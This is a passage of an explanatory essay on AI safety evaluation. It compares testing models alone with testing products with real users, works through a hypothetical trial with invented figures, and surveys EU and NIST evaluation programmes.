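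The result also counts against testing interfaces alone. A designer who tried the verification prompt only on Claude would conclude that it works, and might put it in a product that runs on GPT-4o, where it would do nothing. A company that switches to a cheaper model but keeps the same interface takes the same risk. The evidence applies to the combination tested, and Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that researchers state which model, software and setting their results cover, and write "not measured" for the rest.

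### Safe for which user?

The context in the Oxford formula includes the user, but most tests leave the user out. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in those fields invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a chronic illness, large debts and no family nearby. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of every answer on a seven-point scale, once without the user's profile and once with it.

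Without the profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". With it, the same answers stayed at 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability but fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe", for users with high vulnerability.

People may mention their circumstances when they ask. The researchers tested the effect of this by adding up to five personal details to the questions and collecting new answers. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but the ratings with and without the profile still differed by about a point. The results did not differ significantly between the details that users said they would share and those that professionals thought most important, because the two lists were nearly the same.

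The ratings come from an AI model, and nobody checked them against experts' judgements. The rater may mark an answer down just because it has read about debt and illness. The size of the drop is therefore doubtful, but the direction is plausible, because advice to try fasting is more dangerous for a person with diabetes. An interface can help by asking about such conditions or remembering them, but a test that never specifies a user would not measure that benefit.

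Tests that do include a user often assume a cooperative one. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,490 conversations, some used to build tutoring benchmarks and others from real educational chatbots. In the benchmark conversations, students answer the tutor's questions and follow its hints. Real students did this less, and often ignored the hints and asked for what they wanted. That isn't always bad for learning, since some students only need to check one step. But a developer who tuned a tutor on the benchmark would be preparing it for the kind of student who will seldom use it.

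### What a test of the model alone does well

Testing a model through its API is faster and easier than testing it through an app. A benchmark can run overnight through the API, and another laboratory can repeat it. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions in three hours to avoid overloading the apps. At that rate, the 7,290 questions for one system would take about six days of continuous running. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy each message into ChatGPT by hand. Some companies' terms of use also restrict automated access to their apps, so outside researchers may face legal risk.

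Results from an interface test also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a system prompt in minutes and some products change every week. Downloaded model weights don't change, so results from testing them apply for longer. This advantage is smaller for models behind an API, because a company can change what the API serves without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same named service twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

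The strongest reason to test the model is that one good test can cover many future interfaces. Suppose that skilled testers, with the best available tools and the model's refusals switched off, get it to complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An ordinary chat app built on that model should succeed no more often, so evaluators don't need to test each new app for the same ability. The EU's code for makers of general-purpose AI uses this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation methods that match what potential attackers can do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

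Such an estimate needs a margin for tools that don't exist yet, since a different harness nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. It also has to come from real effort, because an ordinary API score isn't an upper limit on harm. GPT-5, for example, behaved worse in the ChatGPT app than through the API. When Vishwarupe and colleagues describe evidence from a model-level test as an "upper bound", they mean a limit on what the test can establish about a product.

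Even a perfect upper estimate of a model's capability puts a bound only on the chance that an attempt succeeds, and perhaps on the damage from each success, but not on how many people try. A test of Grok's image editing in May 2025 would not have shown that users would later request millions of images.

Tests of the model alone also miss how much people trust its answers. The best answer an expert can get from a model is the wrong measure of harm from bad advice, because members of the public ask incomplete questions and get ordinary answers. In the British medical trial, people often failed to act on good answers. A stronger model may even make its remaining mistakes more dangerous, if people stop checking because it is usually right.

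To assess the risk of catastrophic misuse, where even one success is too many, developers should therefore test the model first and as thoroughly as they can. They should assess everyday harm to large numbers of people by testing the product with users.

### A test of two models and three interfaces

Suppose a company runs an app that answers questions about home safety, such as which cleaning products are safe to use together. It wants to replace its current model, A, with a newer one, B. It is also considering three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, a chat that asks questions before it answers, and a single answer above a page of search results. The numbers in this example are invented.

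The company recruits adults and randomly assigns each to one of the six combinations. A seventh group uses a search engine with no AI answers. Each person gets a problem to solve, along with photographs of a room and a cupboard, and writes down what they would do. Photographs are better than a written description because participants have to decide for themselves what to mention. Nobody handles real chemicals, and everyone sees the correct answer at the end.

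The main outcome is the share of people whose final plan is dangerous, according to two graders who don't know which group a plan came from. The company also records how confident people are and whether they ignored correct advice from the AI. Recording ignored advice helps to separate a fault in the model from a fault in how the product presents its answers.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the product, including those who are old, read poorly or speak another language at home. An online panel would miss many of them. Kempermann and colleagues advise looking at vulnerable users separately, so the company makes them a third of each group and adjusts the overall averages to match the real population.

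The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the share of dangerous plans is p₁ in one group and p₂ in another, then

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 10% from 5%, the company needs about 430 people in each group. It also wants to know whether an interface helps one model more than the other, as the verification prompt did in the Oxford test, and that takes about twice as many. It settles on 900 per group, or 6,300 people. The 300 vulnerable users in each group are enough to tell 10% from 18%, but not much less.

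At $8 each, the participants cost $50,400. Two graders who spend a minute on each plan need 210 hours, which costs $21,000 at $100 an hour. Two staff members for two months cost $60,000, and computing costs $1,000. The total is $132,400, about 7% of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. Before the experiment starts, the company also runs the ordinary test of the models, which gives each one a full written description of the problem.

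| Dangerous advice or plans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, full description | 3% | 1% |
| People with the ordinary chat | 10% | 5% |
| People with the chat that asks questions | 6% | 3% |
| People with one answer above search results | 14% | 11% |
| People with a search engine and no AI | 7% | 7% |

(The last row is one group, repeated for comparison.)

Model B does better than model A in every row that involves AI, so the benchmark ranked the models correctly. But it did not show that B would be more dangerous above the search results than A is in the ordinary chat. A company that upgraded from A to B and moved the model to the search page at the same time could report a better benchmark score while more of its users came to harm.

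The difference between interfaces grows when the riskier one gets more use. Compared with ordinary search, model B lowers the rate of dangerous plans by 4 percentage points in the chat that asks users questions and raises it by 4 points on the search page. If the chat gets 1 million risky questions a month and the search page gets 10 million, model B prevents 40,000 dangerous plans in the chat and causes 400,000 on the search page. Only some of these plans would lead to an injury.

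The company can't recruit people who intend harm, so to test for misuse it could give paid testers the same number of hours with each of the six combinations and count how many forbidden tasks they complete. Testers work harder than most casual abusers, so the count would be a better measure of how well the safeguards resist effort than of how many users will attempt misuse.

Nobody could repeat a two-month trial for every change to a product. The company could instead send a few hundred fixed questions through the live app each week, which costs little because it doesn't face the limits on outside researchers. It would run a new trial, perhaps with only the affected groups, after any of these changes:

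- a new model, or a new rule for which model answers which request
- a system prompt that alters the tone, the length of answers or what the model refuses
- new memory, tools or permission to act without approval
- a more prominent place for the answers, or automatic publication
- the removal of a warning, a filter or a confirmation step
- a new group of users, such as children or people on a free plan
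- a doubling in the number of users
- weekly results, or reports of harm, outside their normal range

Several of the earlier cases would have met one of these conditions. X's edit button, for example, made an existing function more prominent. The stray instructions that reached Grok in July 2025 are harder to catch, because nobody at xAI knew that the prompt had changed. Weekly test questions would probably have missed a fault that lasted 16 hours, so a public bot needs a check that runs every few minutes.

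### What rules and programmes examine

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI applies to makers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The European Commission describes these makers as a small number of companies. Under a principle of contextual assessment, they should still consider the software that a model may become part of. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they also have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world and gather information that doesn't come from testing the model. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

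Other European rules regulate products rather than models. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks. The EU's ban on AI tools for intimate images also applies to products, so a company could test its model thoroughly under the code and still break the law by adding a button that generates such images.

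Binding guidance, which the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration reissued, requires US federal agencies to assess each use of AI, including the people and procedures around it. It applies to the government's own use of AI, not to products companies sell to the public. The Knight essay criticizes the British and American government institutes that test new models for moving toward assessing models on their own. Their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied mainly on standard benchmarks. The essay favors starting with a harm and looking for the best place to prevent it, which may be the model, the product or neither.

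Murray and colleagues observed that company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of that policy, criticizes a rule that stopped further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level, because the company would by then already have a critically dangerous model. That is a good reason to test models during training, before they have any public interface. In practice, companies also judge products, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. But adding a button or a free plan doesn't change what the model can do, so a capability threshold wouldn't require a new assessment.

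The closest official programme to the trial described above is ARIA, run by NIST, the American standards agency. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks, including planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. Each application went through model testing, red teaming and field testing, in which ordinary people use the product under conditions close to real life. NIST expects field tests to reveal what content people encounter, and whether, how often and for whom it does good or harm.

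The pilot was small and its tasks were mild, so it provides little evidence about dangerous products. NIST has continued with both kinds of evaluation. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen before, beginning with image analysis, as ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports. In September it published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style tests. Taking part is voluntary, and GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme, so a company can still sell a product that does badly in a field test.
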